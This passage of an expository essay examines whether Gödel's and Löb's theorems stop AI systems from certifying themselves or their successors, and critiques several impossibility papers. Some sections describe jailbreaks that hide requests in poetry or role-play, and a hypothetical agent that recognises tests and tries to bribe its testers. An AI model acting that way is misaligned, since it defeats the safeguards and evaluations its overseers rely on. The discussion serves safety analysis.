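Suppose that Aₙ costs 60 cents today, and the inductor assigns equal probability to its price on day f(n) being 95 or 25 cents. By the theorem, the probability that Aₙ is true and its later price is above 90 cents is at least about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The two later prices average 60 cents because, by a related theorem, today's price equals the expected later price.

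The inductor trusts its later judgement of Aₙ before it has settled Aₙ. It gives Aₙ only 60 per cent today, but it would treat a later price of 95 cents as strong evidence for Aₙ. PA cannot trust its own proofs in this way, because by Löb's theorem it can prove "if PA proves Aₙ, then Aₙ" only if it also proves Aₙ.

The exact theorem makes the condition "above p" gradual, so that a later price just above p gets little weight and the weight rises to full over a small interval. With a sharp cutoff, a self-referential sentence would be a counterexample. Let Aₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is not above 90 cents". Its price settles at about 90 cents, so the inductor gives a probability of about 0.1 to the later price being above 90 cents. The right-hand side would then be about 0.09, but the left-hand side would be 0, because Aₙ is false whenever the later price is above 90 cents.

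Both theorems describe prices in the limit and give no useful rate of convergence. They don't specify a day by which the price of Con_T(f(n)) will exceed 90 cents. A market that meets the criterion would still meet it if the prices on the first billion days were replaced with arbitrary numbers. So nobody can tell from a finite record of prices whether a system is a logical inductor, and being one guarantees nothing about its price for a given sentence tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also makes no decisions, so it does not by itself solve the problem of approving a successor.

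### Trust as not wanting to modify the successor

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, and the two agents can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of an agent with those properties trust the later ones. The agent only compares expected utilities, whereas the logical version of the problem required a proof that the successor's actions meet a goal.

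Standard decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an agent that follows a standard theory will refuse to pay once it has seen heads, because it gains nothing by paying. Such an agent would want to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay.

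Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by evaluating actions with the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy that assigns an action to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

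The agent in this theorem needs little trust in its later versions, because it fixes all its actions in one calculation and leaves them nothing to decide. The theorem also conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent can't foresee the particular decisions of a smarter successor.

UDT 1.0 chooses an action separately for each observation, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it believes there is an 80 per cent probability that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. The agent would benefit from modifying itself to press green both times.

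The theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases with the coordination assumption that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too, because the agent's trust in itself rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

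They therefore prove a third theorem, in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will select. A self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best option. This is like estimating exactly how good its next chess move will be before it has found the move. Demski and colleagues consider this requirement almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also needs expectations about expectations. The framework of Christiano, Yudkowsky and their co-authors would support these, but it is not computable.

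Logical induction would be a more realistic basis, but UDT relies on an agent's initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's initial prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and expect even the improved results they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

The definition also does not require the trust to be deserved. An agent that is wrongly certain the reservoir cannot overflow will see no reason to change a successor with the same belief.

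### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) considers a different replacement for proof. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating two events as independent until someone finds a connection. For example, a number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If x is near N, and the primality of x and x + 2 is treated as independent, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². This predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, where there are four. It also predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

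The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, with probability 1. But one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Once someone points this out, the estimate has to drop from 1 to 0. The original estimate accounted for chance, but not for the possibility that the argument had missed something.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. The estimator can revise its guess whenever it receives another argument, whereas a proof checker accepts a valid proof permanently. They list six desirable properties, including that estimates add up correctly, agree with proofs and aren't changed by irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six. They also don't expect every valid argument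 to improve the estimate, since an argument can reveal only one of two errors that had cancelled each other out.

None of the six properties concerns whether an estimator trusts itself, though such an estimator conceivably could. This trust would be a best guess, open to revision, so the estimator could expect its own estimates to be reasonable without ruling out every argument that might overturn them. A proof of soundness, by contrast, has to exclude all errors in advance. No one has yet constructed a suitable estimator, so it is unclear whether this would work or which self-referential sentences would cause trouble.

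### Confidence over many decisions

An agent that uses probabilities can trust beliefs it has not yet formed, which Löb's theorem prevents when the agent relies only on proof. But a calibrated expectation about its later beliefs does not guarantee that they are true. If an agent is right about 99 per cent of the successors it approves with 99 per cent confidence, one in a hundred is still unsafe. In a chain of 100 such approvals with independent errors, the chance that every successor is safe is about 37 per cent. Proofs that each change preserves the previous version's safety do not accumulate risk in this way, provided the theory behind them is sound. To keep the total risk of an endless chain small, the chance of error at each step would have to shrink fast enough for the sum to stay small, and the theorems about logical inductors do not guarantee such a rate.

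Calibration is also measured as an average over many claims. Someone who can choose which proposals to submit may look for the ones the agent wrongly approves, just as an attacker looks for the rare input that breaks a proof checker. The average error rate then no longer predicts how often the agent will be wrong about the proposals it receives.

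## Reading theorems that say an AI system cannot be certified

Since 2025 several papers have used Gödel's theorems or their relatives to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as safe or accurate. Most of them contain a valid proof, but of something narrower than the abstract suggests. Four questions help a reader find the difference:

1. What is the theorem about? It might be a formal theory, a program or a string of characters.
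2. Does it cover every system at once, or this one in particular? A method can fail for some programs and still work for the one at hand.
3. What does "certify" mean? It could mean proving a claim, deciding it by an algorithm, testing it on examples or merely assuming it.
4. What do the assumptions exclude? A theorem about systems that never make a false claim doesn't apply to a system that occasionally does.

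### From all programs to one

Many of these papers rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as returning 0 on every input, but not properties of how it is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

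The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M halts on w. Suppose an algorithm D could decide whether any given program returns 0 on every input. For any M and w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w, discards the result and returns 0. If M halts on w, the new program returns 0 on every input. If M doesn't halt on w, the new program never returns anything. Applying D to the new program would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which contradicts Turing's result, so D can't exist. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

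Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but people can still prove the property for a particular program, such as that the one-line program "return 0" returns 0. The most common mistake is to conclude that they can't. A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting whatever it can't handle, as Rocq does with some recursive functions that would halt. And people can write a program with the proof in mind, as Carneiro did with Lean4Lean's counter, instead of looking for a proof about a program they are given.

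A particular theory may be unable to prove that a single program behaves correctly. For example, PA cannot prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will run forever. But PA + Con(PA) can prove this, and the designer of a reservoir controller doesn't need to include such a search in it.

*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice and Gödel for the claim that no universal algorithm can guarantee future safe behaviour. That is true of a universal algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system can't be verified. Haider goes further in a paper on AI containment, writing that Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and other results "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". Haider's definition of complete control includes predicting everything the AI does. But if an AI controls a reservoir's gates and a mechanical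 stop keeps them from closing too far, the reservoir may be safe from overflowing even though nobody can predict what the AI will do.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) sketches a proof that no agent can compute, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its predictions remain accurate. The paper suggests that this result helps explain why self-verification must "inevitably degrade". But the result doesn't imply that any agent's self-checks get worse over time.

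A trained network may still be hard to verify. Nobody wrote its code with a proof in mind, and finding a proof afterwards may be hopeless in practice, though Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is.

### Minds and machines

The earliest over-reading of this kind was the claim that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds surpass machines, which the philosopher John Lucas made in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989. As Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) summarise the argument in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, people can see that Gödel's sentences are true, so they have mathematical insights that no machine can have.

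Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the Gödel sentence G of a theory T is true if T is consistent. A machine that proves exactly the theorems of T proves this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, and so seem to know something the machine can't prove, a person also has to know that T is consistent.

Most mathematicians would assume that PA is consistent. But Lucas and Penrose need their argument to work for a machine that matches a person's own mathematical reasoning, so the person would have to know that this reasoning is consistent. The standard reply is that people can't prove this about themselves either. According to Panigrahy and Sharan, objections of this sort go back to Turing.

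### A system that is accurate and trusted

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related theorem that states the extra assumption openly. They consider an AI system that either answers a question or abstains, and define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- It is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on a mistake.
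- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can solve it too, with a probability above zero.

They prove for several tasks that no system has all three properties. The first task is deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Let A be a system for this task, and assume for now that A always gives an answer and uses no randomness. Their Gödel program runs A on the Gödel program's own code. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops and returns 0.

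| A's answer about the program | What the program does | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Loops forever | No |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | No |
| "Don't know" | Stops | A has made no claim |

An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and the program halts.

The argument shows that if A is accurate, the program halts. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can conclude that the program halts. A may be able to derive the same conditional, just as PA can prove that G is true if PA is consistent. But if A relied on its own accuracy and answered "well-behaved", the program would loop and the answer would be false.

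People who trust A can solve the problem because they have an extra premise and because the program doesn't depend on their answers. A second AI system with the same premise could solve it too. A program like this could also depend on a person's answer. Suppose a program phones Maria to ask whether it will halt, loops forever if she says yes, and halts otherwise. Anyone who trusts Maria never to make a false claim can conclude that it halts, but Maria can't say so without being wrong.

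The theorem concerns what an accurate system has to leave unanswered. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that A is accurate. For example, a system that always answers "don't know" is accurate, and the proof takes one line. A more useful system, which answers only when it finds a PA-proof, is accurate if PA is sound.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes never answer. Here the Gödel program takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of A being run on P:

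1. If the record isn't a valid run of A on P, return 0.
2. If the record ends with A calling P well-behaved, run P on these same two inputs and return its output with "Not" in front.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

Checking a finite record always ends. If A is accurate, P halts whenever step 2 runs it, so the Gödel program halts on every input. Suppose some run of A classified the Gödel program as well-behaved. Given its own code and the record of that run, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this last part without assuming that A is accurate, but it needs that assumption. Otherwise, the program might keep calling itself and never return an output. This doesn't affect the theorem, which already assumes accuracy.

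Other versions cover planning, finding paths in graphs and any property to which Rice's theorem applies, provided that A always terminates and that running A doesn't itself decide whether the calling program has the property. In a version with a deadline of T steps, a short proof shows that, assuming A is accurate, a certain program won't halt within T steps. A can't confirm this within T − c steps, for some constant c. With more time, A can answer correctly, because its answer then makes the program stop only after the deadline.

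### When the system gives probabilities

To test whether probabilistic answers avoid the impossibility result, Panigrahy and Sharan replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" in a nonzero fraction p of its runs on a program, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt".

The new Gödel program runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether p is above one half. The program loops forever if p seems to be above one half, and otherwise it stops.

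- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with a probability of at most 0.01, which is far too low for a calibrated A.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the estimation may never finish, and the program halts with a probability of at most 0.1. This is also too low.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99, which is too high.

So a calibrated A never answers "halts", and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99. The theorem as stated also includes the claim that A always abstains. That doesn't quite follow, because the margin of 0.25 would still allow A to answer "does not halt" in about a quarter of its runs.

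This definition requires calibration on every program. Ordinary calibration is an average over many claims, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about one contrived program and still be well calibrated. So the theorem doesn't rule out a human-level system that is trusted and calibrated in the ordinary sense.

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case. They accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and say that all three goals may be compatible under looser definitions. Training a new system to handle the old Gödel program doesn't remove the limit, because the new system has a Gödel program of its own. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may in practice meet problems that involve calls to themselves.

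The paper appeared at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing after anonymous review. An earlier version, also titled *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), has the same theorem but uses "safe" for "accurate" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for "human-level reasoning". Its discussion therefore begins with the claim that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible. A reader who takes "safe" in its everyday sense will draw a much larger conclusion than the theorem supports. An accurate system can still cause harm, and a system that occasionally makes a false claim may cause none.

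### Guardrails and incompressible strings

Two other papers start from a version of Gödel's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity close to a million.

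Chaitin showed that a sound theory T can't prove K(x) > n for any x once n is large enough, even though K(x) > n is true for all but finitely many strings. Suppose T could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through T's proofs, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > 1,000,000 for some x, and print that x. The program needs about 20 bits for the number n and a fixed amount of code for the search. If the total is under a million bits, x has a shorter description than T proved possible, so T isn't sound.

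Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts to a language model. The theorem is that no checker can verify every truth about blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The unverifiable truth in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt. This statement is about how far x can be compressed, not whether x breaks the policy. For example, a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts. A simple text search can identify all of them, even though for most of them no checker can prove how incompressible they are.

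It would be a poor policy, because a user can ask about bombs without using the word. Vassilev describes real attacks of this sort, which hide the request in poetic language, role-play or pictures made of keyboard characters, and cites tests in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. This is good experimental evidence that current guardrails are weak. The theorem doesn't add to it, because the proof doesn't address the gap between a written rule and the harm it is meant to prevent.

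A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short algorithms can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify that statement as confirming the theorem, but a checker should not verify a false statement.

Vassilev's article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, describes the journal as peer-reviewed and announced the result as a proof that "we can never render AI completely unassailable using conventional security models". The practical advice, to keep searching for prompts that get through and to update the guardrails, is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it.

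Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev's paper as a key inspiration. Here x records one decision of an AI system: the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for large enough n, a sound theory T proves no statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

This is correct, and it already follows from Chaitin's argument, because T can't prove the second half. But Hasan then infers that T can't certify all compliant decisions of high complexity. That would require P(x) itself to be unprovable for some of those decisions.

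A speed limit shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a system takes a long camera recording as input and outputs a speed, and the policy is a limit of 50 km/h. The recording may be as incompressible as we like, but checking the decision only requires comparing two numbers. So for each compliant decision, PA can prove that it complies.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of P(x) to each decision. This can save the verifier from searching for a proof, but only if one exists. If the inference were right, some compliant decisions would have no proof in T to attach. The paper lists no journal, so it may not have passed peer review.

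### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), makes the broadest claim. For systems that stay fixed, it combines Rice's theorem with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations, but accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether the property holds for any one fixed configuration, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful. Engineers usually work with one configuration or a limited family of them.

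The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor both have a given property or both lack it. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because this agreement is itself a property of what the program computes.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger corollary, that even if we already know a program has the property, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will. The paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, the property is halting on every input, and the rule produces a successor that behaves like the original program on input 0 but never halts on any other input. No successor has the property, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The original question was undecidable only because the algorithm's input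 did not include whether the original program had the property.

The corollary also states that lasting certification is available only once the system stops changing what it computes. As a counterexample, suppose the property is "returns an even number on every input" and each modification adds 2 to all of a program's outputs. To meet the theorem's conditions, the modification adds 1 instead if the program returns 0 on input 0. A system that starts by returning 2 on every input will return 4 on every input after one modification, 6 after two, and so on. It never stops changing what it computes, yet PA proves by induction that it returns only even numbers. Amin's gate gives a lasting guarantee in the same way.

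Another theorem in the paper concerns verifiers that see only a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others will pass. The theorem is correct and is a fair warning about test scores. But Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many cases. A verifier that reads the code doesn't have to inspect them all, just as PA proves that 0 + x = x for every x without trying each number.

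The paper also argues that anything able to supervise a general AI system must itself be one, so every supervisor needs another supervisor, without end. That may be true if the supervisor has to work out everything the system might do, but not if the system has to supply a proof with each proposed action, since a small kernel like HOL Light's can check proofs that it could never have found. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and its drawback, which is that the system can't take a safe action if the proof that the action is safe is too complex for the checker to accept.

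## Testing the analogy between a formal system and a trained network

The published impossibility theorems at least state assumptions that a reader can check. More often, people argue in a single sentence that no AI can vouch for itself because no system can prove its own consistency. Some writers are more careful. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents its comparison with Gödel only as a "historical analogy" and states that its results do not follow from his.

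Written out, the one-sentence argument has three premises:

1. No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.
2. A trained network is a system of this kind.
3. A network could vouch for itself only by proving its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem proves the first premise, under the conditions on axioms and provability given earlier. A conclusion about a language model also requires the other two premises, and both are doubtful.

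### What a language model's theorems would be

PA's theorems are the sentences that follow from its axioms. A language model has weights, which are numbers set by training, and nobody has a list of sentences from which its answers follow. Running on a computer doesn't make the model a formal system either, since a pocket calculator also follows fixed rules but doesn't prove statements about itself.

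The nearest thing to a theorem is perhaps a statement to which the model answers "yes". Even this depends on the wording of the prompt and, unless the model always picks its likeliest answer, on chance. Ahrenbach quotes the logician Raymond Smullyan on "a complete parallelism" between reasoners who believe statements and systems that prove them. But Löb's theorem carries over to a reasoner only if the reasoner's beliefs meet the derivability conditions. If □P means "the model answers yes to P", the conditions become:

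| Condition | What it requires of the model |
|---|---|
| D1 | If it answers yes to P, it also answers yes to "Would you answer yes to P?" |
| D2 | If it accepts "if A, then B" and also accepts A, it accepts B. It also accepts this rule about itself. |
| D3 | It accepts "If I would answer yes to P, I would also answer yes when asked whether I would." |

Self-reference is not a problem for the analogy, since English has the phrase "this sentence". But the derivability conditions have to hold for every sentence, and language models don't reliably draw even simple consequences.

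Gu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* with 350 questions and four rewordings of each. One question asks whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. One rewording replaces the conditional with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining." A system whose assertions were closed under deduction would give the same answer to both versions.

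GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions, including the original, correctly for only 60.3 per cent of them. It did much worse on contrapositives (72.4 per cent) than on sentences put into the passive voice (98.7 per cent), so it had trouble mainly with the logic. The best model, o4-mini, answered all five versions correctly for 96.9 per cent of the questions.

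More reasoning did not reliably help. With its reasoning setting on high, GPT-5.4 improved from 50 to 94 per cent on nested negations but fell from 92 to 20 per cent on questions about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions. These answers mostly show that the model failed to draw a consequence, not that it asserted a contradiction.

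Gu and Chen generated their questions from templates. They ran the tests in April 2026, so newer models may well do better. But even a perfect score would not establish closure, because closure also covers consequences that take millions of steps to derive.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) tries to apply a Gödel-style theorem to a language model by treating the model as a system of rules for rewriting symbols. The theorem requires the system to be coherent and able to encode statements about its own derivations. According to the paper's appendix, practical language models probably lack this ability, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

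One could force the analogy by defining a theory U whose axioms are the sentences the model accepts and whose theorems are all their logical consequences. A program can list the axioms by running the model, so Gödel's theorem applies to U if U contains enough arithmetic. But if the model accepts a single contradiction, U is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including Con(U). The model accepts only a small part of U, so we can't infer from this how far to trust the model.

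### Contradictions without collapse

If PA proved one contradiction, it would prove every statement in its language, but language models contradict themselves fairly often and keep working much as before. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares models' responses to a claim and to its complement. When the models could see relevant evidence, the responses were exactly consistent for 215 of 288 pairs for Qwen and 210 for Llama, so about a quarter of the pairs failed to match. For every model tested, replacing a claim with its complement caused larger discrepancies than paraphrasing it.

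These mismatches don't commit Qwen to both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation. A model asked to derive an arbitrary sentence from a contradiction can probably write out the steps, but its answers to other questions need not change.

Consistency also guarantees less for a network than for a formal system. If a consistent theory contains Robinson arithmetic, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true, because the theory could confirm a counterexample to a false one by calculation and would then contradict itself. A network could answer, however the question is worded, that a certain program never prints a negative number, without ever working through the step at which the program prints −3. Its answers would then be consistent with each other but false. So a proof that a network never contradicts itself wouldn't show that its answers are mostly correct, which is what users want.

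### A network as a finite computation

People can also reason about a network from outside, as they would about any other program. Its weights stay fixed once training ends. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) notes that practical transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a fixed number of digits at each step. If input length is also limited, there are only finitely many inputs. Any property that one can check for each input and output is then decidable by trying every input, and if it holds, even Robinson arithmetic can prove it.

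Testing every possible input is practical for a small network. Suppose a reservoir controller reads three sensors, each reporting one of 256 values. It has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a computer testing 100,000 a second would finish in under three minutes. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of that length, which is a finite number but too many for anyone ever to test.

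A cleverer method might avoid trying every input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard it is to decide whether a transformer accepts any input at all. Many safety questions have this form. For example, verifying that a network never accepts a message with a missing password means checking whether it accepts any such message. Their results cover encoders, which classify text rather than generate it.

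| Setting | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Any input length, idealised arithmetic | No |
| Any input length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | No |
| Inputs of at most n symbols | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how n is written |
| Any input length, fixed number of bits | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

No known method is fast on every case of an NP-complete problem, and provably no such method exists for a NEXPTIME-hard problem. The undecidable cases require a network that can distinguish ever more positions in its input, which real hardware with a fixed number of bits can't do.

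In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) reach an even more discouraging bound for their own model of fixed-precision transformers. Deciding whether a transformer accepts no inputs, or whether two transformers accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. These problems are so hard because a small transformer can describe a very complicated set of inputs. A finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time, may have to be doubly exponentially larger to describe the same set.

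As with Rice's theorem, these results cover all networks at once, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

An AI agent that stores notes and runs for years is harder to treat as a finite table. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is still finite, because physics limits the universe to about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years. In a theory about finitely many objects, one can replace "for every x" with a list of cases and decide every statement. Such a theory can't express its own consistency in Gödel's form, because Gödel's consistency sentence covers infinitely many proofs. Hibbard concludes that agents can avoid the Löbian obstacle.

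The finite universe removes the impossibility, but as Hibbard accepts, no agent could work through lists of this size. It would have to look for shorter proofs and might not find them. If it searched using ordinary arithmetic, it could certify its own proofs up to a fixed length, but by Friedman's lower bound the certificate must grow with that length.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

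People rarely need a system that never makes a mistake. They accept doctors, bridges and software with a low enough failure rate, and they can estimate that rate by testing.

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the tasks it will meet. If testers draw n tasks independently from the same source, the probability that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.0497. So if the true rate were above 0.1 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would end without a failure. Statisticians express this as an upper limit of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The limit after a clean run is roughly 3/n:

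| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent, which may still be acceptable.

Suppose someone checks 3,000 proofs in a theory T and none ends in a contradiction. Con(T) is a claim about every proof in T, and the shortest proof of a contradiction may be longer than any they checked. Checking another million proofs would not rule this out. If the proofs were chosen at random, the result would put an upper bound on how often contradictions appear among proofs chosen that way, but Con(T) requires that there be none. A single contradiction would also make every sentence provable in T, whereas a network that fails on one task in 5,000 still gets the other 4,999 right.

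Gödel's theorem wouldn't prevent a network from running such a test on itself and reporting the count. The count's credibility would depend on who chose the tasks and who graded the answers.

### What the limit leaves out

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 tasks and produce 100 close variants of each, they may learn little more than from 30 trials, which give a limit of about 10 per cent. Gu and Chen allow for this by computing their margin of error from 350 families of questions rather than from all 1,750 questions.

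The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A reservoir controller may pass 3,000 trials based on ordinary weather and fail in the first major flood. If users give a language model a new kind of work, the old trials no longer show how well it performs.

Rare triggers are worse, because someone may look for them. If one input in ten million sets off a harmful response, 3,000 random trials have about a 0.03 per cent chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

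A system may also behave differently when people test it. Hibbard considers an agent that runs in a simulation and can infer from its model of the world that it is being tested. It might then try to bribe the testers into changing the simulation in its favour. He proposes to let the simulation finish before anyone looks at it, and to define the agent's goal in terms of the simulated world, so that the agent gains nothing by behaving well just to be released. This could work if the designers can write the goal as a formula. Training doesn't give them that direct control over a network's goal, and if the network has learned to recognise tests, more trials of the same kind only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

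### Hibbard's objection and a reply

Hibbard objects more generally to basing AI safety on proof. He argues that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and that requiring logical certainty makes a system too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also considers the certainty an illusion. A proof that a controller will keep a reservoir from overflowing assumes that the water sensor and the computer's memory work, and an agent can only estimate the probability that they do. Hibbard would therefore estimate the risk of failure and try to reduce it.

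Anonymous reviewers raised a similar objection when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked them to assess MIRI's papers. One expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic where it helps but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agrees that advanced AI will almost certainly not be logic-based, but replies that "Diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems". He adds that heuristics approximating a method that wouldn't work probably won't work well either.

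Soares is right about diagonalization, the technique behind Gödel's self-referential sentence. Panigrahy and Sharan's program defeats any accurate system that classifies programs, whether the system uses logic or learned weights. The construction produces questions that the system can't answer, but it doesn't establish how often such questions arise. Another reviewer thought the problem would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this and guessed that the real disagreement was over how hard it is to align a very capable AI system without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

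Another, more concrete reply to Hibbard is that a system that learned from data can still use logic, as language models do when they write Lean proofs. Hibbard allows that an agent could search for proofs in PA if people asked it to, but he thinks it could judge its own actions with a finite theory. If a capable learner instead reasons about its own code in PA, Löb's theorem limits what it can prove there, however it learned to do so.

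### Where the theorems apply to networks

Suppose a network writes proofs and Lean's kernel checks them. If the kernel is correct, every statement whose proof passes is a theorem of Lean's type theory. If that theory is consistent, the network will never produce an accepted proof that the theory is consistent without an added axiom. More training can help the network find proofs, but it can't change which statements are provable.

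The theorems also apply when a network may change itself, or build a successor, only after proving the change safe. The post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, gives a reason to insist on proof. When modifications rely on testing, their risks add up, as in any long chain of approvals based on high confidence. To keep the total risk of catastrophic failure below 1 per cent over 1,000 modifications, each would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take some 300,000 trials without a failure for each modification. Proofs from true axioms avoid this problem, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about code to be realistic.

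One commenter on the post asked why the paper's model should be more relevant than a chess program that improves itself by adopting the weights that win more games. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, such a program proves nothing about its successors, so the theorems don't limit it. Its designers can tolerate some bad updates, since a lost game does little harm. The case for proof is strongest where one bad update could cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

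The choice of specification can also make the theorems apply. A claim about behaviour, such as "The controller never opens both gates at once", may be provable. But "Everything this system will ever prove is true" covers all the system's future reasoning, and if the system reasons in a theory T, proving that claim in T would require proving reflection for T. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes the related point that an agent meets the obstacle when it reasons about its own future behaviour, even if it never builds a successor. Designers can often avoid the problem by specifying what the system may do instead of requiring that all its conclusions be true.

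### What blocks self-certification instead

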